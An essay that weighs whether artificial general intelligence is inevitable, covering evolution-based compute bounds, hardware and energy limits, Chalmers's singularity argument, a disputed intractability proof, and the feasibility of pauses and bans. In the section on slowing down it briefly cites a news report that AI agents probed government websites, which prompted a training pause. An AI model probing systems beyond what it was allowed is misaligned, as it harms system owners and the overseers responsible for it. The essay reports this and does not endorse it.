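Brains are the best evidence that general intelligence is physically possible. If a brain is a physical system whose relevant workings a computer can reproduce, some program exists that would make a fast enough computer as capable as a person. Carlsmith assumes that computers can emulate human thought, but the philosophers John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose held that they cannot.

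Even then, someone still has to find the program. People have always known from watching birds that flight was possible, but nobody flew an aeroplane until 1903.

Evolution shows that a search can produce human intelligence without understanding or planning. Engineers who understand something about the problem should therefore need no more computation than evolution used, which Cotra estimated at about 10^41 FLOP. If this is a true upper bound, enough computing power would make AGI possible even with no better method than trial and error.

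One of the bound's two flaws is that Cotra counted only the computation in nervous systems, although evolution also relied on the Earth's environment to test every animal. An engineer would have to simulate that environment or find a substitute that needs less computation.

The other is a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. If it evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion, repeating the search with a fair chance of success could take a billion times as much computation, or 10^50 FLOP. Crows and octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from our ancestors, which suggests that some of the steps were not so unlikely. But they never developed science or engineering.

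### Can hardware get that far?

ITPro reports that the largest known AI data centres have the computing power of 15.8 million H100s, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP per second. In a year they could perform 5 × 10^29 FLOP, so 10^41 FLOP would take them 200 billion years. But if their computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI found for chip sales, in about 28 years they could perform 10^41 FLOP in a single year. With growth of 50% a year, reaching that point would take 64 years.

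Energy is a harder limit. An H100 uses about 700 watts, and at that efficiency 10^41 FLOP would take roughly 100 million times as much energy as the world uses in a year. Better chips can reduce this, but Landauer's principle limits how much. Even if each FLOP erased only one bit at room temperature, 10^41 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^20 joules, almost half of the world's yearly energy use, and real chips erase many bits per FLOP. Unless engineers learn to compute without erasing information, no plausible growth in hardware will let anyone repeat evolution by brute force on Earth.

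The bound can still matter, because better algorithms reduce the computation required. If they made training a billion times more efficient, the requirement would fall from 10^41 to 10^32. But AGI would then depend on successful research as well as hardware.

Predictions that hardware will stop improving have a poor record. Moravec recounts that in the mid-1970s engineers published articles explaining why chips could not get much smaller, and that similar warnings came in 1996. Both times, research laboratories already had solutions.

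Growth in supercomputer speed has slowed, though. The speed of the fastest machine doubled every 13 months between 1993 and 2008, but every 19 or 20 months between 2008 and 2026, and it doubled only once in the last four of those years. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the November 2026 ranking had only 27 new machines, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. This happened because AI data centres were buying the chips, not because chips had stopped improving. Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold yearly growth is for the chips those data centres buy. A forecaster who followed the speed record, as Bostrom did in 1998, would now see a slowdown during an AI boom.

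Speed is only one requirement, and memory is another. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the memory to store 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

### Arguments with a way out

The broadest argument that AGI will eventually arrive does not rely on computing trends. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes Bostrom's hypothesis that people will eventually gain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that science and technology keep developing. If the existence of brains means that AGI is physically possible, the conjecture implies that AGI will arrive.

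But the conjecture applies only if people keep trying, so it cannot support the claim that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does. People flew to the Moon and then didn't return for half a century. That doesn't contradict Bostrom, because they had stopped trying, but it shows how much his conjecture depends on continued effort.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more detailed argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It builds on the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 observation that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design better machines. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one that exceeds it, and "AI++" for one that far exceeds it. He argues that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after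 that.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, a lack of inclination and active prevention.

One of his arguments for the first step is that people could copy a brain. The table lists the argument's three premises, along with his condition.

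| Premise | What would support it | Does a computing trend help? |
|---|---|---|
| The human brain is a machine | biology and physics | no |
| People will be able to emulate it before long | computing power, brain scans, knowledge of neurons | partly |
| An emulated brain would be AI | evidence that the copy behaves like the original | no |
| No defeater intervenes | politics, economics, luck | no |

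Computing power matters for only one premise, as one of three things that emulation needs. Emulation also needs more computing power than Moravec's forecast assumed. He allowed about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one, because he was counting on efficient programs that reproduce what large groups of neurons do together.

Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was software, and he did not rely on the trend either. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. Like Bostrom in 2008, he was much more confident that it would arrive than about when.

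### A proof that learning is too hard

Chalmers's argument would survive if one route to AI turned out to be infeasible. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and other cognitive scientists and computer scientists claim to have proved that the route companies are now taking, learning from data, cannot feasibly create human-like intelligence.

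They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, with as many examples as she wants of situations and what people do in them. She must find a program of limited length that responds as a person might, but it only has to do so somewhat more often than chance. They show that a method that always found such a program in a reasonable time would also solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe nobody can solve efficiently. If that belief is right, no such method exists. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

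If the proof applies to real AI, exponential growth in computing power would help little. For problems like this, the time needed can double with each extra unit of input. Effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year, or 3.4 doublings, so at that rate each year of growth would let the engineer handle situations only about three units longer.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy disputes that the proof applies, because it relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. A method that works for every possible pattern of behaviour may be impossible, but human behaviour is one particular pattern and may be much easier to learn than the worst case. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that this pattern is hard to learn, and account for the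 fact that each learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

This objection seems logically right to me, and chess illustrates it. Mathematicians have proved that the time needed to play perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. Deep Blue still beat Kasparov, because the board has only 64 squares and beating an imperfect player did not require perfect play.

Human beings also pose a problem for the proof, because evolution and childhood produce human intelligence, apparently without solving an impossible problem. Evolution never had to match a given pattern of behaviour, as the proof's imagined engineer does, and that difference could explain how it succeeded even if the proof is right. But AGI doesn't have to match one either, because it only has to do the work and may do it differently.

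### Choosing to slow down

People can decide not to do research even if it would succeed. Chalmers's "active prevention" was hypothetical in 2010, but in 2026 companies interrupted the training of their own models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reported a broader pause in September, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. Hong has since tried GPT-6.2 Astra at Epoch AI, so the pause did not prevent a newer model.

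These pauses were designed to be temporary. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) likewise asked for slower development, not an end to it. It called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

How much a pause delays AGI depends on who joins it. If the leading company were three months ahead of the next one and gave up AI for good, it would delay AGI by at most three months, unless other companies followed its example or had depended on its discoveries.

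A worldwide pause would delay AGI longer, but the delay could still be shorter than the pause. Suppose every company stopped training and research for a year but kept buying chips. At the growth rates since 2020, better algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. The companies would lose a year of progress on algorithms but could use their new chips to catch up on the rest, so a 12-month pause would set them back by five or six months. Governments would have to restrict chips as well to get the full year's delay.

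Preventing AGI is much harder than delaying it, because a ban would have to last indefinitely. If a worldwide ban had a 98% chance of surviving each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance were 99.9%, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century. A ban that depended on ten countries, each with an independent 1% chance of leaving in any given year, would have about a 50% chance of failing within seven years.

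Cheaper computing would make such a ban harder to enforce. Nostalgebraist's point about Cotra's anchors, that any computation becomes affordable if prices fall for long enough, also applies to people who want to evade the ban. A university or a criminal group might later be able to afford a training run that only a few companies can pay for today. A ban would therefore probably need to cover chip production, where enforcement through TSMC and ASML is still convenient.

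AGI could still be prevented. The basic technique for cloning a person has existed since Dolly the cloned sheep was born in 1996, yet nobody is known to have done it. But few people stand to gain much from human cloning, whereas AI companies already earn $100 billion a year and governments see military uses for AI. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) describes a government that does not want to slow down even when company heads ask for it.

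Political will can change faster than hardware. A serious accident might produce a treaty restricting AI development within months, and a war might end one. Someone who says AGI is inevitable is predicting that every such treaty will fail or never be signed, and no trend in computing power can show that.
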